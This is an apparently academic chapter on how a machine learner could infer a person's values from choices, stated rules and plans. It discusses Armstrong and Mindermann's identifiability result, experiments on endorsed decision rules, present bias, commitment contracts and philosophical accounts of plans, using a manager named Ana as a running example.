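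If Ana says she would refuse to lend a member of staff fifty pounds and then lends it, her plan was a bad forecast. It may also have been a bad statement of what she cares about, but that depends on things the experiments seldom record, such as whether she learned something about the borrower that her plan had not allowed for, and whether she is glad about the loan a week later.

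## When a person's rule and choices conflict, which shows what they value?

Suppose Ana, now a manager, has lent fifty pounds to one of her staff but still says she wants to lend her staff nothing. Her statement is an *endorsed rule*, meaning one that a person wants their choices to follow, whether or not those choices do. If she also believes she was right to lend, no complete plan fits both views, so she has to give up either the rule or her approval of the loan.

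A learner inferring what Ana values has the same problem, which it can't solve even by observing all of her choices.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function represents what the person values. The planner, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. Together they produce the policy, $p(R) = \pi$, and the learner sees only $\pi$. The theorems about identifying rewards from several environments assumed one possible planner, the exponential choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know the planner.

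Without knowing how a person turns preferences into choices, we can fit every reward function to every policy, because for any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. Three extreme pairs of a planner and a reward function illustrate the problem. Suppose Ana lends whenever a colleague asks.

| Planner | Reward for lending | Reward for declining | What a helper who maximised this reward would do |
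|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what Ana does | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Help Ana lend |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Stop Ana lending |

The last row describes someone who pursues the opposite of what she values and makes no mistakes in doing so. It predicts Ana's behaviour as well as the other two rows do. Observing her in new environments won't distinguish the three, because each pair can be extended to fit whatever she does there. Plans don't help either if the learner treats them only as choices in environments that nobody visited. Whatever a machine does on Ana's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible loss.

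Preferring simpler explanations wouldn't rule out the last row of the table, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suppose that the shortest program for Ana's behaviour has 10,000 characters. Any correct account of her values and errors also yields her behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than that. The three pairs in the table need only those 10,000 characters and a few extra lines. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her and when. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

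The paper acknowledges that this last step is an argument, not a proof, and the whole result assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The problem of opposite values is harder to avoid. Negating both the planner and the reward in the realistic account, whatever it is, leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so a learner that prefers simple explanations still can't tell whether Ana wants what she gets or hates it.

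People still infer each other's values all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. In their example, opposite motives could explain the same choice. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing as if his hand is stronger. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose.

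Asking Alice doesn't settle the question by itself, because her answer is behaviour too, and a planner that minimises her reward could have produced it. Her answer helps only if the learner assumes that people mean such answers, at least under good conditions. Endorsed rules suggest a fairly modest assumption of this kind: if someone sees one of their rules next to a choice that breaks it, and wants to change one of the two, the one they want to change was the error. This assumption can hold even if people choose badly and break their own rules most of the time.

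Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's own assessment is enough to settle the question. What people count as rational varies between cultures and individuals, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions or with an argument they have just heard. How serious this problem is depends on what people do when they see that their rule and choices conflict, which experimenters can test.

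### Savage's correction of his own choice

Leonard Savage, whose theorem about coherent choice under uncertainty came up earlier, is the best-known person to catch himself breaking his own rule. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave him two pairs of gambles to choose from. Savage later described a version of them using a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
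|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. But his own theory included the *sure-thing principle*, under which anything two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

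A learner that had recorded only Savage's first choices would have inferred that he had a special preference for certainty. A learner that also knew his rule could have predicted that he would correct those choices, or at least asked him whether he would. But Savage had built a theory on the rule, so he had good reason to side with it.

### Paying people to choose rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people correct themselves in the same way. They call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding both the choice and the rule. Their experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

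The first was about rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Participants saw 18 rules in random order, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Six were standard rules of decision theory:

- *Irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A when only A and B are available.
- *Dominance*: if A gives a better chance than B of winning more than any given amount, choose A.
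- *Transitivity*: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- *Independence*: if you choose A over B, choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C.
- *Branch independence*: if two mixtures share a part, replacing it with another part in both should not change your choice.
- *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, choose A over B every time.

Another six were *control rules*, each the reverse of a standard one. Under the control rule for transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. A participant who endorsed rules to please the experimenters, or to save effort, would have endorsed these too. The remaining six were meaningless and made the pairs of opposites harder to notice.

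For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to determine their choice or preferred to choose for themselves, and this answer could affect what they earned. Suppose the question about irrelevant alternatives was randomly selected for payment, and a participant chose A from lotteries A, B and C. If they had endorsed the rule, it would then select A over B for them, and they would play A for real money. Otherwise, they would choose between A and B themselves. Participants didn't know in advance which lotteries a rule would apply to, so endorsing it meant trusting it for any of them. The experimenters also didn't reveal which rule they were applying, because someone who knew that a control rule would reverse their choice could have picked the lottery they didn't want.

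In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took many of these from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules. In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices on one screen, with an explanation. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and their revised answers could again affect their payment.

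Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time, but endorsing a rule did not predict following it. Participants who endorsed a standard rule broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who did not endorse it, a difference that could be due to chance. This shows that a sincere endorsement can be a poor predictor of choice, but the lotteries were designed to make people break the rules, so little can be inferred from these rates about ordinary life.

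When participants saw a conflict with a standard rule, they changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the control rules, they changed the choice in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. Results varied widely among the standard rules, however. The last three columns of the table give percentages of the conflicts with each rule, omitting a few cases in which people changed things some other way.

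| Rule | Endorsed it | Endorsed its opposite | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

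Dominance was the most popular rule, yet people changed their choices to fit it less often than for any other rule. It is hard to believe that they wanted a worse chance of winning money. Some probably didn't see how the rule applied, even with the explanation in front of them, and others may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a given rule and 40% the last time. This rise is not statistically significant, but in a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, the share rose from 33% to 65%. A learner therefore shouldn't interpret an unresolved conflict as a considered decision to accept it.

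Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people that tested only independence. Three quarters endorsed the rule and one quarter endorsed its opposite. But when people saw a conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, and to fit its opposite in 31% of cases. So at least some people who move towards a rule are just following whatever rule they are shown. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed the choice about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did the two about equally often. We wouldn't expect that if careful thought led everyone to Savage's conclusion.

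### Which rules people correct themselves by

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They confirmed that people prefer every standard rule to its opposite, and that endorsing a rule doesn't make people follow it. But they objected to the analysis of the revisions, which had treated each conflict as independent evidence, although some people contributed many, and had given more weight to rules that more lotteries tested. After correcting for this, they found that people moved towards the standard rule significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

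This doesn't mean that people reject the other four. When their choices conflicted with consistency, people changed the choice 79% of the time, the highest figure in the table, but so few had endorsed the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts to compare with. The weak evidence for independence is more worrying, because the online experiment had far more data and still found no difference.

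The same paper reports a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 participants, of whom 78% endorsed the rule and 51% endorsed its opposite. Participants who endorsed the rule broke it 18% of the time, and those who didn't endorse it broke it 19% of the time. On average, endorsers who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is clear, so the original finding holds for this rule. But the two figures were 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data, so participants in the new sample corrected violations much less often. Half of the new participants had endorsed the opposite rule, even though it reverses their own choices, which suggests that many were not reading closely.

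Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct themselves when a rule is simple. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, and people may not recognise when they have broken these rules. Consistency, perhaps the simplest rule, doesn't fit this pattern, though the seven conflicts may explain that. Elsewhere they interpret violations of independence as a genuine rejection of the rule. If people don't see the conflict, a learner should explain it better and ask again, but if they reject the rule, the learner should stop applying it to them.

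There is some evidence that people reject independence. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people problems like Allais's, then showed them arguments about their choices and let them choose again. Many still broke the rule. The study had only 29 participants and the gambles were imaginary, but Humphrey and Kruse have since found the same in larger experiments with real money. The arguments were about the gambles themselves, unlike the abstract rule with its coloured circles, so it is less likely that people misunderstood them.

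Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original experiment had made the rules look better than they are. Any sensible rule is attractive next to its absurd opposite, and the participants had seen no reason to break one. One such reason is regret, as in this pair from their own experiment:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
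| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery gives a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%, so dominance requires choosing Lottery 1. But if the last column comes up, someone who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who dreads this might knowingly violate dominance and take Lottery 2.

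Herweg and colleagues removed the control rules and called the remaining four "choice assistants". They displayed most lotteries in a way that made such regrets visible, and had participants review all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had endorsed or broken it. Endorsement fell to 61% on average, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and obeying the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional.

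Much of this apparent reversal of the earlier result comes from whom the researchers counted. Someone who never endorsed a rule and goes on breaking it has no conflict to resolve. When Herweg and colleagues left such people out, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence. These figures are more relevant to a learner that knows which rules a person endorses. They suggest that people who endorse dominance but break it have usually made a mistake, while violations of the other three rules could easily be either mistaken or intentional.

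Some of the disagreement remains even when researchers count in the same way. Under the same title, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the original method to 95 conflicts from a group that saw the lotteries in the original format. Participants changed the choice in 11% of cases, dropped the rule in 36% and left 52% unresolved. For the same four rules, the figures in the original experiment were 44%, 14% and 38%. None of the 95 conflicts concerned dominance, because nobody in that group broke it, but the contrast also holds for each of the other three rules. The experiments differed in their lotteries, their wording and the way participants made revisions, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, a learner can't treat an endorsed rule as a fixed standard, and Armstrong and Mindermann were right to worry that people's judgments about their own errors depend on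 how the question is asked.

Ana's rule might fare better. In these experiments, participants judged the experimenters' abstract rules about gambles unrelated to the participants' lives. Ana made her own rule, knows what it is for and can tell at once when she has broken it. But she might defend it out of pride, which few people would do for branch independence.

### Three readings of the loan

Ana's loan may have been a mistake, her rule may have been too simple, or she may have no settled view about lending to her staff. A learner should record something different in each case.

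If the loan was a mistake, the learner should keep the rule and leave its estimate of how much Ana values lending unchanged. The loan is instead evidence about her planner, specifically that she tends to give in when someone is in tears. The learner could then offer to delay such requests until the next morning. The best test for a mistake is whether she would undo the loan if she could do so at no cost and without anyone knowing. But if she would undo it only because she was never repaid, she is unhappy with the outcome, which doesn't make the decision a mistake.

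If the rule was too simple, Ana stands by the loan and wants to amend the rule. Perhaps the employee's wages were late because of the company's own error, which she hadn't considered when she made the rule. The learner should then add an exception and record the fact that triggers it. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by the economist Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues that it is natural for a general rule to conflict with a judgment about a single case, and that people generally need not abandon either. But people can invent an exception to excuse any lapse. The learner should ask Ana about another employee whose wages were late for the same reason, but whom she likes less. If she would lend to that person too, the exception is probably genuine. If not, she may have been favouring the first employee, which could be what the rule was meant to prevent.

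The same test applies to people who disagree with Savage. Someone who takes Gambles 1 and 4 may explain that winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is worse than merely winning nothing. The table of tickets then leaves out something they care about, and once we include it, the two choices are no longer identical. A learner should record that aversion only if it also appears in other choices. Otherwise, we could make any choice fit any rule by describing the outcomes finely enough.

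If Ana has no settled view, the learner should record that she has none. It should keep both possibilities open, prefer actions that would be acceptable under either, and ask her before doing anything that only one of them supports. It shouldn't average the rule and the loan into a policy of lending half the time, which she has never endorsed. An unsettled view is easy to mistake for a corrected error. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. That person may have had no preference to correct, and may have used the rule to form one.

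For this reason a single answer isn't enough. Suppose that the learner gives the three readings equal probability and asks Ana whether she would rather take back the loan, amend the rule or leave both alone. Suppose also that her answers would have these probabilities:

| | Take back the loan | Amend the rule | Leave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan was a mistake | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| The rule was too simple | 10% | 70% | 20% |
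| No settled view | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If she says she would take back the loan, the probability that it was a mistake rises from 33% to 65%, and there is still a 27% chance that she has no settled view. If she gives the same answer a month later, those probabilities rise to 84% and fall to 15%, respectively. If her second answer is instead that she would amend the rule, she most likely has no settled view, with a probability of 50%.

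The calculation treats the two answers as independent under each reading, so the second answer adds much less evidence if Ana just remembers what she said the first time. The learner can reduce this problem by changing the wording and order of the questions. It could first remind her of the rule and ask about the loan, and later describe the employee's situation and ask whether a rule should stand in the way. If her answer depends on which comes first, that is evidence that she hasn't made up her mind. The learner needs to interpret even a consistent answer carefully, because Ana made her rule expecting to feel differently on the day. Whether she endorses the loan may depend on whether the learner asks her while the employee is still in the room.

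## What do plans about one's own later choices reveal?

Ana decided to lend nothing to her staff partly to guard against the temptation she expects to feel. People make similar plans about saving, drinking and going to bed early, and they tend to break them in a predictable way, by putting off things that are unpleasant now but beneficial later. Economists attribute much of this to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks.

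### Present bias

Suppose the effort of exercising lowers Ana's utility by 6 on the day she does it, and the benefit raises it by 9 the day after. She multiplies any utility that comes after the current day by 0.6. On Monday, both the effort and the benefit of exercising on Tuesday are in the future, so she values it at 0.6 × (9 − 6) = 1.8 and plans to exercise. On Tuesday, only the benefit is still in the future, so she values exercising at 0.6 × 9 − 6 = −0.6 and stays at home.

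A learner that knows the cost but assumes no present bias will wrongly conclude from the refusal that the benefit is less than 6, and watching her stay at home every Tuesday for a year will make it more confident. A learner that sees only the plan will correctly conclude that the benefit is more than 6, but it can't put an upper limit on the benefit. It also learns nothing about the bias, because on Monday the bias multiplies both the cost and the benefit by 0.6, and it will wrongly expect her to go to the gym.

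A learner that sees both can do better. Let $b$ be the benefit and $\theta$ the weight Ana gives to anything later than now. The plan shows that $b > 6$, and the refusal shows that $\theta b < 6$, so

$$6 < b < \frac{6}{\theta}.$$

This is possible only if $\theta$ is below 1, so the learner knows there is a bias. A lower limit on either $\theta$ or the benefit now also gives an upper limit on the other. For example, if $\theta$ is at least 0.5, the benefit is less than 12, and if the benefit is at least 9, $\theta$ is less than two thirds.

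Comparing days that take different amounts of effort narrows the range further. Suppose Ana goes when the effort is 5 but not when it is 6, and plans to go when she expects it to be 8 but not when she expects 10. Then $\theta b$ is between 5 and 6, and $b$ is between 8 and 10, so $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 0.75. Her choices on the day alone could never show this, because they depend only on the product $\theta b$. A benefit of 9 with a weight of 0.6 leads to the same choices on the day as a benefit of 5.4 with no bias.

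Tom's plan for a short contract helped a learner because he would act on it. Ana won't act on her plan, but it still helps, because the learner can measure her bias by the gap between her plan and her choice.

The calculation assumes that Ana foresaw the effort correctly. If she expected an effort of 6 and found on Tuesday that it was 9.5, she would plan to go and then stay at home even without present bias. In that case, Tuesday's choice would be the better guide to what is good for her.

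### Naive and sophisticated planners

Economists call Ana *naive* if she expects on Monday that she will go, and *sophisticated* if she correctly predicts that she will stay at home. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for both. Their simulated agents divide a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets how steeply they discount. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so an agent would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then prefers the $100 when day 30 comes.

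The agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting up close even if a vegetarian café is better overall. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, comes close to a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The two differ in one assumption about their later choices. Alice assumes she will still discount rewards from the present moment, while Beth assumes she will discount afresh at each step.

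The learner works backwards from the route, using Bayes' rule to compare combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error. Alice's route makes little sense for someone who just wanted a doughnut, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. So either she chooses very erratically, or she is naive and prefers the café, though not by enough to resist the doughnut. In effect, the learner infers an abandoned plan from the first part of her walk. Beth's detour is more ambiguous, because if there is a closed noodle shop along the way, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

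In another test, an agent chose the doughnut shop at two lunches and the café at one. The learner gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A learner that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred the doughnut shop and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same three lunches, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could easily have been evenly split, but the participants weren't simply counting visits.

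People rated temptation the best explanation of Alice's route when they knew that she was well informed and had seen her choose the café before. Participants without that background more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer shop or that she preferred the one she chose. A learner that could ask Alice where she was going when she set out would have much less to guess.

### Commitment devices

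If Ana is sophisticated, she might agree on Monday to pay a fine of 2 on Wednesday unless she exercises on Tuesday. On Tuesday, staying at home is then worth −1.2 to her and going is worth −0.6, so she goes. Economists call this a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes or penalises options and offers nothing in return. A person without present bias has no use for one, and a naive person doesn't expect to need one. Signing up therefore looks like ideal evidence for a learner, because it is a real choice that reveals both the person's plan and their expectation that they would otherwise break it.

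Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the idea with a rural bank in the Philippines. After a survey of 1,777 current and former clients, the bank offered 710 of them an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they chose. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, yet 28% opened one. The survey had asked whether people would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and whether they would rather have 200 in six months or 300 in seven. Women who were impatient only in the first case were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, although the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. For men the difference was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

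After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group, or about 80% of their initial savings. But bank staff had also visited a third group to encourage saving, without offering the account. The offer group's average gain over the third group was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although clients assigned to the offer were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

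Clients mostly seem to have still accepted their plans when the chosen date arrived. They left the savings in place in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached that date. The small balances weaken this evidence, because half of all accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2, which nobody had much reason to withdraw.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, compared people's plans for work with their later choices about the same work. Their main results come from 80 participants at Berkeley who spent several weeks transcribing blurry Greek letters and playing a version of Tetris. Participants divided the tasks between two dates a week apart, first a week before the earlier date and then again on that date, knowing that a random draw would pick one of their decisions to count. They did ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so their experience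 of the effort was equally fresh each time. This makes misjudged effort a less likely explanation for any gap between plans and choices.

On average, participants planned to do 26.6 tasks on the earlier date, but when that date came, they chose to do only 24.1, about 9% fewer. This implies a weight of about 0.89 on the future. In similar decisions about money, the weight was at least 0.97, so a learner shouldn't assume that someone who is patient about money is also patient about work. In the work decisions, 29% of participants leaned towards the future rather than the present.

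The weight of 0.89 may also overstate people's patience, because each choice made on the day had only a 9% chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) compared choices made two days before the work with choices made just before it, and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain.

In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues let participants make their advance decisions much more likely to count, and 59% did so when it was free. These people had earlier put off 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for those who declined, so here people who chose commitment tended to be more present-biased. But when commitment cost 25 cents, 91% preferred to stay flexible. That may not mean much, because a task took less than a minute, and preventing a few minutes of work from slipping by a week is hardly worth 25 cents.

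### When people sign contradictory contracts

A study of 1,248 gym members in the American Midwest raises the most serious doubt about such evidence. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered people a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer is never better financially, yet 64% took it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. The researchers then offered the same people $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. About three in ten took these contracts. Nearly half of those who had taken a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold.

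No plan explains wanting both a contract to make at least 12 visits and a contract to make at most 11. Participants understood the terms, since those who expected to make many visits thought they would probably fulfil the first contract and probably not the second. Excluding people who failed the attention or comprehension checks barely changed the results. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, or feel some pressure to accept an offer. Even random mistakes can inflate demand when few people want a contract. If 5% want one and 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% will sign, and only about a third of those who sign will want the contract.

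Sophisticated people may also have good reason to refuse. Suppose the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its benefit is 0.8, and someone gives the future a weight of 0.8. Without a contract, they go whenever the effort is below 0.64. A contract with a penalty harsh enough to make them always go helps on days when the effort is between 0.64 and 0.8, but this gain is slightly smaller on average than the loss from going on days when the effort exceeds the benefit. With a milder penalty, they pay on the days they stay at home. Consistent with this, telling participants how much people overestimate their attendance made them less likely to sign up for more visits.

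Carrera and colleagues also measured how much participants valued higher payments per visit. Someone who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If they would pay more, they presumably also want the extra visits that the money would induce. Unlike mistakes in yes-or-no choices, mistakes in these valuations roughly cancel out when averaged. On a conservative estimate, participants valued each extra visit by their later selves at $1.78.

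Participants forecast that they would make 11.5 visits without payment, but they made 7.2. Using a model, the researchers estimate that a visit has a later benefit of $9.66, and that people give future benefits a weight of 0.55 but expect to give them 0.84. The benefit of a visit therefore counts for about $5.30 when people decide whether to go, though they expect it to count for about $8.10. So most people knew they would undervalue later benefits, but underestimated by how much.

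Commitments may become better evidence as people gain experience. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) found that workers whose output varied most with payday were more likely to choose contracts that could only cost them money, and that this link grew stronger over time. A learner should therefore trust a renewed commitment more than a first one, and could offer the opposite commitment as a check.

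### Why a plan might have authority

Knowing that Ana is present-biased doesn't settle which of her judgments a machine should serve. Carrera and colleagues estimate that taking the 12-visit contract left people worse off by an average of $18.69, but they measure this loss by people's long-run preferences. They acknowledge that this standard is common but controversial. Using it for Ana requires an argument that her judgment on Monday should count for more than her judgment on Tuesday.

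Michael Bratman's account of intention offers a defence. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other and with themselves, so they settle some questions in advance. Settling them would be useless if every change of mood reopened them. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes the stability of intentions as "their rational resistance to reconsideration". Much of this resistance involves no deliberation, because people have habits about when to reopen a question. On this view, Tuesday's reluctance is only a momentary ranking and doesn't cancel Monday's plan. But Bratman also wants to avoid a kind of "rule-worship" in which people stick to a plan for its own sake.

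Some plans are worth reconsidering. According to White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, Bratman thinks it irrational to abandon a plan if one can foresee regretting doing so, and the philosopher Warren Quinn thinks a reasonable plan still binds if the planner correctly anticipated all the facts, including their own later preferences. Ana's plan seems to meet both conditions, since she may well regret staying at home and could have predicted on Monday that she wouldn't feel like going.

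Quinn's own example shows that plans can matter even without present bias. A man wears a device that sends a current through his body, with a dial from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one step for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so it always seems sensible to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and would give it all back to be rid of the pain. A learner that had recorded only his thousand choices would conclude that he liked each setting better than the last, and so liked the final one best. A plan to stop at 300, say, would give the learner evidence that it couldn't get from any single choice.

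White argues that the plan can't be what makes stopping rational. If the man never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000, he has broken no rule about revising plans, but he has clearly gone wrong. White instead judges his choices by the plans it *would have been* reasonable to adopt at the start. If that is right, Ana's plan has authority because it was sensible, not because she made it. A learner would then have to assess plans as well as record them, and could give some weight to the plans people would have made if asked.

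It is still hard to say what is wrong with departing from a plan once. White cites a case from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman in which someone plans to stop at setting 25, decides on reaching it that she prefers 26, and goes on to stop there. Nothing bad follows, and she gets the setting she prefers. A learner that classified this as a lapse would give the plan too much weight.

### When the later self knows more or values other things

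If Ana wakes up on Tuesday with a sore knee that her plan didn't account for, hardly anyone would want the machine to hold her to the plan. The right response is less clear when the later self knows something the earlier one could not have known, such as how it feels to face a colleague in tears. On Monday, Ana has the advantage of weighing benefits and drawbacks while both are equally far off, but the drawbacks are also less vivid to her then.

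Values can change too. This problem is especially hard with *advance directives*, documents in which people state what medical treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Suppose a woman writes that if she ever has severe dementia, doctors should not treat her for pneumonia. Years later she has dementia, seems to enjoy her days, and catches pneumonia. She wrote the directive carefully, for exactly this situation, and a person's wishes for the shape of their whole life surely matter. But she could not know what this life would be like, and the patient who would die no longer seems to find it unbearable. Present bias doesn't settle which judgment to follow, because her contentment isn't a passing effect of timing. She will also never be able to look back and say which judgment was right.

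Sometimes values change back and forth. *Uncertain Abilities, Diachronic Agency, and Future Selves* describes Mai, who loves to cook but has an illness that causes bouts of severe fatigue. During these bouts she still believes that cooking is worthwhile, but she cares about it less and is drawn to writing. She can afford to renovate either her kitchen or her study, and her preference depends on how ill she is. The paper argues that neither preference is just a back-up for the other, and that Mai should act like a mediator between two people, adopting an overarching plan that keeps both pursuits open for as long as possible without ruining either. A learner that treated the preferences of her healthy days as her real ones would be favoring them without evidence that her preferences during bouts of fatigue were mistaken.

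Philip Pettit points out that Gibbard leaves open how to plan when one expects one's later self to defect. Ana's complete plan may tell her to exercise on Tuesday. Suppose the gym requires a non-refundable pass, which she can buy on Monday at an immediate cost of 1. If she will use the pass, buying it is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 to her, and if she won't, she loses 1. A sophisticated Ana who can't bind herself should therefore not buy it, though she still thinks she ought to go on Tuesday if she has one. C. I. Lewis, whom Lenman quotes in *The Politics of the Self*, would apparently go further. He described consistency as not accepting now "what we shall later be unwilling to adhere to", which seems to rule out any plan Ana expects to break.

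As with Claire, who never gets past the spa, a learner has to find out what Ana's answer about tomorrow assumes about her willpower. Carrera and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people separately what their goal was and what they expected to do. A learner could likewise ask Ana what she would choose for Tuesday if she could settle it now, and then what she expects to do. The fact that she didn't buy the pass is evidence about what she expects to do, not about whether she values exercise.

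### What a learner needs before siding with the plan

Before siding with Ana's plan, a learner needs evidence that she stayed at home because of when the costs and benefits fell, and not because of something she had learned or come to care about. Two questions on Wednesday would help:

| Why she stayed at home | Does she plan to go next Tuesday? | Would she plan to go if it took much less effort? |
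|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Yes | Yes |
| A sore knee | Yes, if it has healed | Yes |
| More effort than she expected | No | Yes |
| She no longer cares about fitness | No | No |

The table assumes that she says what she would like to do, not what she predicts she will do, and that she remembers how much effort exercising took. If people soon forget the effort, a learner should ask them shortly after they exercise, much as Augenblick and colleagues had participants do some work before every decision.

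Asking whether she regrets staying at home is less useful than asking about next Tuesday, even though regret matters so much to Bratman. By Wednesday, the effort of going would be over and the benefit would be arriving. If she counts only what is still to come, she will wish she had gone, whether the effort would have been 6 or 60. Next Tuesday's effort and benefit are both still ahead, so she has to weigh them against each other to answer.

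Even the right answers don't prove that the extra weight on the present is a mistake. As with the endorsed rules that people broke in a single sitting, the learner needs a normative assumption, and Ana is the obvious person to supply it. But she may reject the extra weight on Monday and defend it on Tuesday, so the learner should favor the plan only if she rejects the extra weight on both days. Locking up her savings would also need a stronger justification than reminding her of what she had planned.

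Ana can also plan for the disagreement itself. For instance, she can accept the machine's offer to delay loans to her staff until the next morning. The delay overrules her only for an afternoon, and it leaves the final decision to a later self who has met the borrower and had a night to think.

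## How can stated policies, advice and deliberation serve as evidence of plans?

Ana has said that she won't lend her staff anything. She might advise a friend who becomes a manager to do the same, and she might change her mind after a night's thought. A learner can use her stated rule, her advice and her later reconsideration as evidence of her plans, but each needs its own observation model. People leave exceptions out of the rules they state, give advice that someone else will have to follow, and sometimes work out what they think only because someone has asked.

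### Statements as choices

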